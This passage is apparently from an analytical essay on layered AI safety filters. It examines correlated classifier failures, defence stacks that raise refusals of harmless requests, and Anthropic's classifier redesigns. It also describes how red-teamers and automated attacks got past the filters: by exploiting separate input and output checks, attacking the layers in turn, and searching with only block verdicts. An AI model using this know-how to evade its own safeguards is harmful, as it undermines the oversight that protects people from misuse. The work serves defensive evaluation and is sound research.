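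The guard model's 3 percent miss rate applies to only one kind of attacker. A different automated search got past it 19 percent of the time with about a thirtieth as many tries. The improbable-wording filter's results varied even more. It blocked every prompt from an older type of attack but none from the evolutionary search. A developer who had tested it only against the older type would measure a miss rate of zero, multiply the filters' miss rates together, and conclude that nothing could get through the stack.

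### Three questions about failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "do these filters fail together?" can mean three different things:

1. If an attacker writes a separate prompt for each filter, do the same harmful requests get past both?
2. If both filters receive the same prompt, do they both let it through?
3. If an attacker works against the assembled stack, how often does the attack succeed?

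Suppose an attacker finds one wording of a request that passes filter A and another that passes filter B. To get past the whole defence, the attacker needs a single wording that passes both, and one may not exist. The safeguards also work in sequence, so an early one can change what a later one receives. For these reasons, tests of single filters don't settle whether the whole defence can be beaten.

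**Separate prompts for each filter.** Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the failure correlation φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values don't establish a substantial shared weakness, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found an average φ of 0.62 between separate runs of the same search against Vicuna with no safeguard. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.03, which is less than the differences between the unprotected runs themselves.

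The likely reason is that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. If Vicuna always answered 74 of the 100 requests and never the other 26, any two useless filters would have a φ of 1. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average φ fell from 0.59 to 0.17. The correlation therefore reflects differences between the requests more than similarities between the filters. It still rules out simple multiplication, which assumes no correlation from any source.

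**The same prompt for both filters.** Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, which the searches had produced. The improbable-wording filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both let Vicuna's own answer through every time. Their φ was therefore exactly 1, which would mean identical blind spots if taken at face value. The unusual-fragment filter blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

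The number of blocked prompts can also overstate how much protection a safeguard adds. The middle-layer probe around Llama-2 blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of those 514 anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the same prompts without any safeguard as a comparison.

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the assembled stack's strength from the separate tests by counting the requests for which the attack had succeeded against every safeguard individually. This is more cautious than multiplying the success rates, because it allows for safeguards failing on the same requests. For the six safeguards without the guard model, multiplying would give about 14 percent, while counting gives 47 percent.

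| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable wording + unusual fragments | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle-layer probe + early-layer probe | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe + instruction to refuse | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual fragments + altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
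| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The stack of six improved on the best single safeguard by seven percentage points, but a developer who relied on the separate tests would have expected 17. When the guard model was included, too few attacks succeeded for the comparison to mean much.

The results for Llama-2 were similar. Without the guard model, 6.3 percent of attacks succeeded against the combined safeguards, while the predicted rate was 1.3 percent. Against the best single safeguard, 5.3 percent succeeded. With all seven safeguards, none of 300 attacks succeeded.

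### Why the predictions were too optimistic

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. For the pairs, however, chance in the attack could explain most of it. Imagine two filters that do nothing at all. An attack on each succeeds 74 percent of the time, and the two sets of results have a φ of 0.62, as in the runs without a safeguard. By the formula for joint miss rates, the attack succeeds against both in

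0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67 percent

of cases. Yet an attack on the assembled pair would succeed 74 percent of the time, because there is nothing to stop it. The prediction is seven points too low even though the filters can't interact. In the measured pairs, it was between seven and nine points too low.

The method overstates protection because an attack sometimes fails by chance. If the attack fails on a request in either of two separate tests, the method counts that request as protected, although another run might have succeeded. Each additional test gives the attack another chance to fail by luck, so even useless filters appear to strengthen the stack. Multiplying makes this worse because it counts Vicuna's own refusals twice, and it would predict 55 percent for the two filters that do nothing.

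Separate tests can also overestimate how often attacks will succeed. In an August 2026 version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the six weaker safeguards separately, and the results predicted that 19 percent of attacks would get through the assembled stack. None of 100 attacks did. The search never found a prompt that passed all six at once.

The August version's filters were stricter than the later version's. In the August version's main tests, the unusual-fragment filter let through 35 percent of attacks. With a threshold based on ordinary instructions instead of the test's own harmless prompts, it let through 64 percent. The later version uses the looser kind of threshold, gives each search its own random seed and repeats it three times, so its figures are more reliable. But the earlier result still illustrates what could happen if edits made to pass one filter usually caused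 an attack to fail another it had already passed.

### What stacking does to harmless requests

The same study provides clearer evidence of interaction in its results for harmless prompts. Of the 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Bad luck in an attack can't explain these extra refusals, because nobody was searching for these prompts, and the result was the same in all three runs.

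Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that change how Vicuna answers. Together, these safeguards cause refusals that neither causes alone. The probes then measure internal activity that the other safeguards have already altered.

On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests implied that the stack would refuse 90 percent, and it refused all but two. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because both sets consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set each adjustable threshold so that its filter would block about 1 percent of ordinary instructions. But people with legitimate questions about medicine or computer security often write prompts that resemble harmful ones.

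Overlap between filters reduces the number of harmless prompts refused. If the seven safeguards had refused unrelated sets of harmless prompts, the separate tests would have implied 81 refusals instead of 60. A filter that catches attacks the others miss is therefore likely to add more of these refusals than one that overlaps with them, because it may also refuse harmless prompts that the others would have allowed.

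In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found an even greater downside for agents. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. They built 65 stacks, each containing one to four of 13 defences, and compared them with an undefended agent.

| Defences | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
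|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| A stack of two | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| A stack of four | 0% | 5.0% |

The stack of four defences blocks attacks best, but mostly by preventing the agent from doing anything. When Chen and colleagues tailored their attacks to each whole stack, the stacks of two and four both let through 8 percent, so having two more defences brought no measurable benefit even on security. The two stacks have no defence in common, so they differ in more than the number of defences.

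Chen and colleagues examined the 38 normal tasks that the stack of four defences failed to complete, and concluded that interactions between the defences caused 30 of the failures. In stacks like this, one defence may remove suspicious-looking text that a later defence needs in order to judge whether an action is justified. Fixing these interactions raised the share of completed tasks from 5 to 35 percent without letting any of the standard attacks through.

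Such stacks are less modular than they look, because their parts interact strongly even if different teams built them. The biological results on modularity may therefore not apply to a stack, even if its diagram shows separate boxes.

Stacking filters can still work. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 attacks on chatbots and found that well-chosen combinations made models substantially safer with little loss of usefulness. They first discarded combinations that made the model's answers to normal questions much worse, then tested the rest against attacks. Because they chose combinations by measuring them, their results support testing whole stacks rather than predicting their strength from the parts.

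### Unlike filters come closer to multiplying

The seven safeguards around Vicuna were a poor test of whether different kinds of filters fail independently, because most of them stopped almost nothing. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied filters that usually worked. These were gates, which check an agent's action, such as a command that would delete files, before the agent carries it out.

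Yang tested five gates on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough that a gate should block them. One gate was a rule layer, a set of hand-written text patterns. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose language models that read each action and decided whether to allow it. No attacker adapted the actions to the gates.

Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5 percent. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed the same action in about 1.1 percent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 percent. When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time.

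The rule layer missed 13.4 percent, more than either of these judges. But combined with one of them, it missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. The rule layer was a better addition to that judge than the more accurate second judge was, because it missed different actions.

Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent" layers. Two gates count as two layers if the rate at which both miss the same action equals the product of their separate miss rates, and as fewer if that rate is higher. The two Claude judges count as 1.32 layers, because 0.105 to the power of 1.32 is about 0.05. Across all pairs, two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rule layer with one judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1.

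Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and paired it with each of the other four. Each pair was equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, about the same as pairs from a single company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a larger panel. Nine language models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated samples, *k* judges with an average correlation φ are worth

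*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones, which comes to about 2.2 for this panel. At the same correlation, the number could never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many judges joined. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The task was not safety filtering, but it suggests that language models share blind spots more generally.

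OpenAI plans to decorrelate its safeguards by training them separately, but these results suggest that separate training may not be enough. The judges in both studies came from companies that train their models separately, and their errors were still correlated. The errors of OpenAI's safeguards may be less correlated, because the safeguards include specialised classifiers. Yang tested only general-purpose chat models and text patterns, so it is still unclear how different two methods must be before their failures stop overlapping.

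### What a filter adds to the others

Yang also measured what each gate contributes once others are in place. For every choice of three judges, Yang compared adding the rule layer with adding the remaining judge. In total, the rule layer caught 31 dangerous actions that the three judges had missed, and the remaining judge caught 21.

Two other results show that a gate's own accuracy is a poor predictor of what it adds to the stack. Yang extended the rule layer with patterns for cloud services, which cut its miss rate by a fifth. This added nothing to any stack with a judge, because the judges already caught every action that the new patterns caught. A second, much cruder set of rules missed 86 percent of dangerous actions but still caught a few that the judges missed.

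A developer who ranks filters by their separate scores could spend months improving one without making the whole defence any safer. The useful measure is how many harmful items a filter catches that all the other filters miss.

Even this figure depends on whether referrals to a human reviewer count as catches. Yang's gates could refer an action to a reviewer instead of allowing or blocking it. One judge missed 1.4 percent of dangerous actions if referrals counted, but 9.8 percent if they didn't. The second figure is the right one for a system without a reviewer. By that stricter count, the rule layer's advantage over a fourth judge grew to 86 catches against 22.

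Yang's findings about the rule layer need some caution. Its miss rate was about 6 percent on two of the three sets of actions but 53 percent on the third, which involved cloud systems that its patterns didn't cover, so a filter that fails independently of the others can still fail about half the time. Yang also couldn't show statistically that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. The data show no sign of a correlation, but they are too sparse to rule out a moderate one.

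Every gate missed most cases in a harder set of risky code from another team. For the pairs of rules and judges, the overlap in missed cases was about midway between complete overlap and what independence would produce. Most of that overlap arose because some cases were hard for every gate, much as Vicuna readily answered some requests whichever safeguard was used.

The largest uncertainty is how well the rule layer would work against someone trying to beat it. Yang's low joint miss rate was measured on actions that nobody had designed to pass both gates. This can matter a lot: the improbable-wording filter around Vicuna went from blocking everything to blocking nothing when the attack changed.

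### Separate testing and the speed of adaptation

Separate tests are still useful for finding filters that do nothing and for choosing filters that miss different things, but they don't measure how well the whole defence works. Yang recommends using separate tests to help choose the filters, then assembling the stack and testing it as a whole, as do Alotaibi and Ahmed. If attackers will adapt to the stack, the test of the whole stack has to include an attacker who adapts to it.

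This counts against the multiplication argument for defence in depth. Filters of the same type together protect much less than the argument implies, though filters of different types may come close on a fixed set of cases. In the tests on Vicuna, one strong guard model also protected better than six weaker safeguards together, so the number of filters is a poor measure of a stack's strength.

Correlated failures make a stack of filters weaker because the filters share a weakness, not because an attacker can get past them one at a time. Such failures therefore don't show that modular defences are easier to search in parts.

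Neither study measured how the number of modules affects the speed of adaptation. Yang tested gates on a fixed set of actions, so nothing adapted. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an adapting attacker, but they gave it a fixed number of generations and recorded how often it succeeded, not how many tries it needed. It succeeded 57 percent of the time against six safeguards and 65 percent against the best one, a difference that could correspond to a small delay or a large one.

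Their stacks differed in which safeguards they contained as well as how many, and the attacker always had full information about the defence. They didn't compare the stacks with a single integrated filter of equal strength, so their results can't separate the effect of dividing a defence into parts from the effect of making it stronger.

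## What happened when separate filters were merged

The tests with Vicuna did not include a merged filter. Anthropic's tests come closer to comparing separate and merged filters, because the company paid outsiders to attack both its separate input and output classifiers and the exchange classifier that replaced them.

### What the separate classifiers missed

Anthropic presented the original Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with, which the company used to generate artificial training examples. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86 percent succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers. According to Anthropic, the classifiers reduced this to 4.4 percent. They also increased computation by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38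 percentage points.

The prompts in that test did not change in response to the classifiers. People who could adapt found a weakness in how the classifiers divided the evidence. The input classifier classified some requests as harmless, and the output classifier did the same for the answers, but the harm was visible only when the request and answer were read together. In the notation used earlier, *p*₁ depended only on the request and *p*₂ only on the answer, so neither could reflect the connection between them.

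Such attacks also made the model less capable. Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one attack and to 49 percent with the other. An attacker who wants useful instructions therefore has to preserve the model's abilities as well as get past the filters. But because the two attacks reduced accuracy by such different amounts, Anthropic thought attackers could probably find others that reduced it less.

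### One classifier for the whole exchange

The exchange classifier first checks only the request. As the model writes its answer, the classifier checks each new batch of text together with everything before it. Anthropic used its standard input classifier for this and had it read the answers too.

The testers had to find one strategy that produced detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic classed an attack as a "high-risk" vulnerability if it worked on at least six of the eight. An attack worked on a question if the answer contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give.

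Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers, or 18.7 per million. They found two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, or 8.8 per million. Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, and these took 27 hours on average. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

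The exchange classifier achieved this while refusing fewer queries on real traffic, 0.038 percent compared with 0.073 percent for the separate classifiers. Anthropic had set the classifiers in both systems to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. The exchange classifier made the safeguards about 50 percent more expensive to run.

### How much chance could explain

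These counts are small. The exchange classifier's tests made up 24.5 percent of the queries, so if the two systems were equally hard to beat, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5 percent chance of turning up in those tests. Two or fewer would then turn up there by chance about one time in four. The 95 percent confidence interval for the exchange classifier's true rate runs from about a twentieth of the old rate to about twice the old rate.

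The difference nearly disappears for universal jailbreaks. The separate filters had four in 695,000 queries, or 5.8 per million, and the exchange classifier had one in 226,000, or 4.4 per million. If the two systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would happen about 64 percent of the time.

The hours testers spent are somewhat better evidence. If the two systems were equally hard to beat, and a tester's chance of success were the same in every hour of work, finding one attack would take at least 3.7 times as long as the average for four others only about 7 percent of the time. But this comparison rests on one attack, and the testers estimated their own hours.

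The calculations also treat every discovery as independent, which probably makes the exchange classifier look better than it should. Anthropic writes in its February 2026 risk report that many of the universal jailbreaks it knows of exploit overlapping weaknesses. If several of the 13 vulnerabilities came from one underlying idea, chance becomes a more likely explanation.

Two later systems also judge whole exchanges. Across all three, testers found eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce such a large advantage over the separate classifiers about 4.5 percent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the newer systems are harder to beat, but weaker evidence that merging is the reason, because by then Anthropic had also updated the classifiers, replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards.

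### What else changed with the merger

The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't expect the difference in models to matter much, because its earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

The difference in classifier size is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the separate design, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 read the requests and a smaller model read the answers. In the merged design, the Haiku-sized classifier read both, which is why it took more compute to run. Some or all of the improvement could therefore have come from using a more capable model to check the answers. Testing two separate Haiku-sized classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, would have distinguished the effect of size from the effect of merging, but Anthropic doesn't report such a test.

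Even if merging caused the improvement, it could have done so in two ways. A classifier that sees the whole exchange may recognise more harmful content, which leaves fewer attacks to find. Or an edit that makes the answer look harmless may now make the whole exchange look suspicious, which raises *q* and makes the attack harder to solve in parts.

The two explanations can predict the same number of tries, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack has to meet two requirements, 1 in 1,000 variants meets each one, and the attacker can tell which have been met. At *q* = 0, the search takes 2,000 tries. It takes 4,000 if each requirement becomes twice as strict, or if the requirements stay the same and *q* rises to two thirds. Anthropic published the number of successful attacks but not the partial successes that led to them, so its results fit either explanation.

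There is more direct evidence that attackers can work through separate filters one by one. In *STACK*, the research organisation FAR.AI tested a stack of input and output classifiers that existing attacks never got past. An attack that dealt with the layers in turn succeeded 71 percent of the time.

### Why the final system has several parts again

Anthropic then replaced the single exchange classifier with a cascade to reduce costs. A small exchange classifier, about a third the size of the main one, screened all traffic and passed roughly 10 percent of it to the larger classifier. Only the larger classifier could refuse, so the small one could flag many harmless exchanges without blocking them.

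The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, and testers found serious vulnerabilities at almost exactly the same rate. Much of the saving came from updating the second-stage classifier rather than from using two stages. According to Anthropic, the updated classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three by itself.

For the final system, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe scores harmfulness by multiplying each number in the guarded model's internal activity by a learned weight and adding up the results. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Anthropic's example, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of one), while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion.

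Probes also make different mistakes from classifiers. Anthropic compared the scores of a probe, a smaller classifier and a larger classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises. The larger classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Combining the larger classifier with the probe stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller classifier.

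This happened even though Anthropic had trained the probe on the same kind of data as the classifiers and used another classifier's scores as its training targets. The probe and the classifiers made different mistakes here because of what each part reads, not because of separate training data. However, the test used a fixed set of exchanges, and the testers had presumably developed many of them against classifiers, not probes. The probe's mistakes might overlap more with the classifiers' if attackers worked against both.

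In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

It blocks the exchange if *z* is too high, whereas in a stack an attack has to pass every filter separately. If the limit were 0, an attack that scored 1 on the probe and −2 on the classifier would get through with a combined score of −0.35, although the probe alone would have blocked it. As in Fisher's model, a good result on one part can make up for a bad one on another.

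In return, the attacker sees only one verdict from the two parts. The probe doesn't trigger a refusal when it passes an exchange on, and a block doesn't reveal which score caused it.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Running cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
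| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but testers would find one vulnerability or none about half the time even if the final system were only as strong as the two before it. The gain in robustness is therefore far less certain than the drop in cost.

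Each of the original classifiers checked only one side of the exchange. The final system still divides the computation into stages, but its classifier reads both sides, and its probe reads internal activity that depends on both. Anthropic's experience is therefore evidence against filters that evaluate parts of an exchange in isolation, but not against using several filters.

Anthropic has since added another part of this kind. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's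 other methods had missed. Claude makes the assessment after answering, and reviewers use it to set priorities, so it adds monitoring but doesn't replace the filters that block answers.

### Newer attacks on the merged design

Who did the testing partly explains why no universal jailbreaks were found in these tests. Participants in the paid programme found none for the cascade either, but Anthropic notes that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

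In February 2026, UK AISI introduced the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330, and required no feedback except whether the classifier had blocked each input. An attacker can therefore guide a search using only the final verdict on each input, whereas the earlier figure of a billion tries was based on the assumption that such an attacker has to search blindly. Merging the classifiers had also left the model's own refusals as a separate layer that attackers could deal with on its own, and UK AISI got past it with a simpler jailbreak that a person had found.

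The attack took months to develop and led to many blocked requests, which would probably have gotten UK AISI's accounts banned if they had not been exempt. UK AISI recommends monitoring for patterns across many interactions, since better classifiers alone may not stop attacks like this.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also suggested that attacks often make the model less capable. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later found that the automated method usually evaded the exchange classifier around three Claude models while leaving the models nearly as capable as before.

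Attacks like this don't seem to have become widely known. In its February report, Anthropic writes that, as far as it knew, no universal jailbreak against its strongest classifiers had been publicly available since May 2025. It had expected such jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. But testers had found some privately, and fixing them took longer than the company had hoped.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding none sets only a lower limit on the effort an attacker needs, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in its tests before the release. The comparison is also between whole products from different companies, so it can't show whether merged filters caused the difference.

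An attack that falls short of a universal jailbreak can still have serious consequences. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and to comply Anthropic had to disable the model for all customers. Anthropic believed the government was responding to a technique that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier works against attackers who adapt to it.

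Narrow jailbreaks may also be useful as parts of a larger attack. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks allows a higher rating when a jailbreak combines with others to create a materially greater risk.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons classifiers. The company compared the system with human testers on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 combinations. The system beat the best human attack in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had run for weeks to months. The 27 and 100 hours may therefore greatly overstate how long either design would hold against attackers with similar tools.

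## Evidence from crop toxins and drug combinations

Safety filters for language models have only a short record, but farmers and doctors have spent decades building multi-part defences against insects and microbes that adapt to those defences. Their experience can help test the objection that evolutionary results don't apply to designed defences.

### Two toxins in the same plant

Bt crops carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins that poison certain insects. The first ones, introduced in 1996, each made a single toxin against some important caterpillar pests. Most newer Bt crops make two or more toxins (Carrière, Fabrick and Tabashnik, 2020, *Can pyramids and seed mixtures delay resistance to Bt crops?*). If these toxins kill the same pest, researchers call the crop a pyramid. An insect that feeds on it has to survive every toxin, just as an attack has to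 pass every filter in a stack.

In *Transgenic plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance evolution*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2003) compared several ways of using the same two toxins, Cry1Ac and Cry1C. They exposed an artificial population of diamondback moths to broccoli grown in a greenhouse. About 10 percent of the copies of one gene in the population gave resistance to Cry1Ac, and about 20 percent of the copies of another gave resistance to Cry1C. Some moths lived on plants that made both toxins. Others lived on a mosaic of plants that each made one toxin, or were exposed to one toxin and then the other.

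After 24 generations, resistance to the two-toxin plants had evolved significantly more slowly than resistance to the one-toxin plants in the mosaic. It had also evolved more slowly than resistance to Cry1Ac in moths exposed to that toxin first in a sequence.

A conference abstract, *Plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2002), gives figures after 18 generations. It appears to describe the same experiment, although it reports lower starting frequencies of 3 and 10 percent.

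| Arrangement | Cry1Ac resistance, share of gene copies | Cry1C resistance, share of gene copies |
|---|---|---|
| Both toxins in every plant | 22% on average | 7% on average |
| Mosaic of one-toxin plants | Over 50% in all replicates | Over 50% in one of four replicates |
| Cry1Ac plants first | Over 50% in all replicates | Not given |

Two toxins in one plant work better because few moths can resist both. Suppose a moth needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive the matching toxin, and moths mate at random. At the starting frequencies in the 2003 paper, 1 moth in 100 would survive Cry1Ac, 1 in 25 would survive Cry1C, and only 1 in 2,500 would survive both. A moth that resists only one toxin gains nothing on a two-toxin plant, because the other toxin kills it. Carrière and colleagues call this redundant killing.

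Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2005) then tested what happens when one-toxin plants grow alongside two-toxin plants. *Concurrent use of transgenic plants* describes moths that began with resistance frequencies of about 10 percent for Cry1Ac and 34 percent for Cry1C. After 24 to 26 generations with both kinds of plant, neither kind still controlled the moths. Among moths exposed only to two-toxin plants, few or none could survive on either kind.

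By the same simple calculation, about 1 moth in 865 could survive both toxins at the start. If one-toxin plants raised the frequency of Cry1Ac resistance to 50 percent, that share would rise to 1 in 35, even with no change in resistance to Cry1C. Like the clicks that help the thief at Simon's safe, one-toxin plants reward a partial solution that would otherwise bring no benefit.

All these arrangements used the same two toxins, so the difference in the speed of adaptation came from whether the moths could encounter one toxin without the other. Alternating between one-toxin crops may not help either. *Rotation of Multiple Single-Gene Transgenic Crops* reports that rotating them did not slow the evolution of resistance in the Asian corn borer, another caterpillar pest.

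However, the greenhouse results come from favourable conditions. *Evolution of Asian Corn Borer Resistance to Bt Toxins* notes that few such experiments exist and that earlier ones mostly tested ideal or nearly ideal scenarios.

### What happened in farmers' fields

Cotton growers in different countries switched from one toxin to two at very different speeds. According to Carrière and colleagues, Australia replaced its Cry1Ac cotton with two-toxin cotton in a single year, 2004. More than a decade later, fewer than 1 percent of the insects in its two main pest species resisted either toxin.

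In the United States, the change took eight years and began only after a related pest, *Helicoverpa zea*, had become resistant to Cry1Ac in the field. Within three years of the new cotton's introduction, more than half the insects in some populations also resisted the second toxin, Cry2Ab. India had not completed the change after nine years.

This matches the greenhouse results but is weaker evidence, because the countries differed in more than the speed of the change. The American pest is naturally less sensitive to Cry1Ac, so the toxin left more survivors from the start.

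Carrière and colleagues warned that cotton with a third toxin, Vip3Aa, would work like a one-toxin crop against insects that already resisted the other two. Later data from the United States support this warning. *Practical resistance to Cry toxins and efficacy of Vip3Aa*, which draws on insects collected between 2016 and 2021, found widespread resistance to the older toxins but not to Vip3Aa. It concluded that Vip3Aa "effectively acts as a single toxin" against highly resistant larvae.

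Gassmann, Brenizer and colleagues (2025) show in *Sequential evolution of resistance by western corn rootworm* that this beetle, whose larvae eat maize roots, became resistant to one toxin and then to a second. Resistant rootworms then did substantial damage to maize that contained both toxins.

*Applying a computer model to evaluate the evolution of resistance* estimates how much this kind of head start matters for the same two toxins. The combination delayed resistance less when resistance to the first toxin was already more common. When 80 percent of gene copies already gave resistance to the first toxin, the two toxins together lasted about as long as the second would have alone. Even without any earlier resistance, the model predicted a delay of five years or less if farmers planted only the required minimum of 5 percent non-Bt maize.

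### Cross-resistance

The moth calculation assumed that resistance to one toxin doesn't help against the other. Biologists call it cross-resistance when it does. The equivalent for an attacker is an edit that gets past one filter and also makes the attack more likely to pass another.

Carrière and colleagues analyzed 80 cases, covering ten major pests and seven sets of toxins. In each case, researchers had bred a strain of insects that resisted one toxin, then measured the dose of another toxin needed to kill half of them or stop their growth. They divided that dose by the dose for a related strain not bred for resistance. A ratio above 1 indicates cross-resistance, and 75 of the 80 were above 1.

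Many of these effects were weak. Weak cross-resistance makes little difference if each toxin is far stronger than needed, but it speeds up adaptation if some ordinary insects already survive. Models suggest that two toxins work best if each alone kills at least 95 percent of ordinary insects, so together they should kill at least 99.75 percent. Only half of the 18 observations that Carrière and colleagues discuss reached this level.

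Other researchers have found cross-resistance less often. A later review, *Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxins*, counts 22 studies in which pests showed none. The difference may be partly because the analysis of 80 cases counted any ratio above 1 as cross-resistance.

Cross-resistance was stronger between toxins that resembled each other in one region, which helps the toxin bind to the insect's gut. Similarity in the other two regions made no clear difference. Cross-resistance therefore depended on similarity in the part of the toxin that the insects could evade, much as Anthropic's probe and classifier made different mistakes because they used different information.

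Insects that have adapted to one toxin can also adapt faster to a similar one. In *Resistance to dual-gene Bt maize in Spodoptera frugiperda*, Santos-Amaya, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) took fall armyworms that already resisted maize with the toxin Cry1F and raised them on maize with two different toxins, Cry1A.105 and Cry2Ab. After ten generations, the larvae could complete their life cycle on the two-toxin maize. Carrière and colleagues think cross-resistance between Cry1F and the closely related Cry1A.105 probably speeds up adaptation in such strains.

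But even a combination of unlike toxins works less well if insects already resist one of them. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (Tabashnik and Carriere, 2025) analyses 998 measurements from 12 field studies to assess maize that combines Bt toxins with RNA interference, a different mechanism that silences one of the rootworm's genes. Where rootworms resisted the Bt toxins, the combination protected roots less well and let more adult beetles emerge, although the researchers saw no sign of strong cross-resistance between the two mechanisms.

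### Why drug combinations work

Doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once because the virus mutates quickly. *Imperfect drug penetration leads to spatial monotherapy* (Moreno-Gamez, Hill and colleagues, 2015) assumes that resistance to each drug takes one mutation, which occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

If the virus infects ten million new cells a day, about 100 of the new viruses each day would resist any given drug. A virus that gained resistance to two drugs in the same step would appear about once in 1,000 days, and one that gained resistance to three would appear about once in 270,000 years. The drugs also reduce the number of viruses, which leaves fewer chances for mutation.

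These figures multiply like the settings of a safe without clicks. They apply only if the virus must gain all the mutations at once. But HIV in treated patients often gains them one at a time, and Moreno-Gamez and colleagues wanted to explain how.

### Places that only one drug reaches

Drugs don't reach every part of the body equally well. Many HIV drugs, for example, reach only low concentrations in the central nervous system, the genital tract and some lymph tissue. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues modelled a body with three kinds of place, connected by migrating viruses:

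| Place | Drugs present | Viruses that can grow there |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary | None | All |
| Single-drug compartment | One | Those resistant to that drug |
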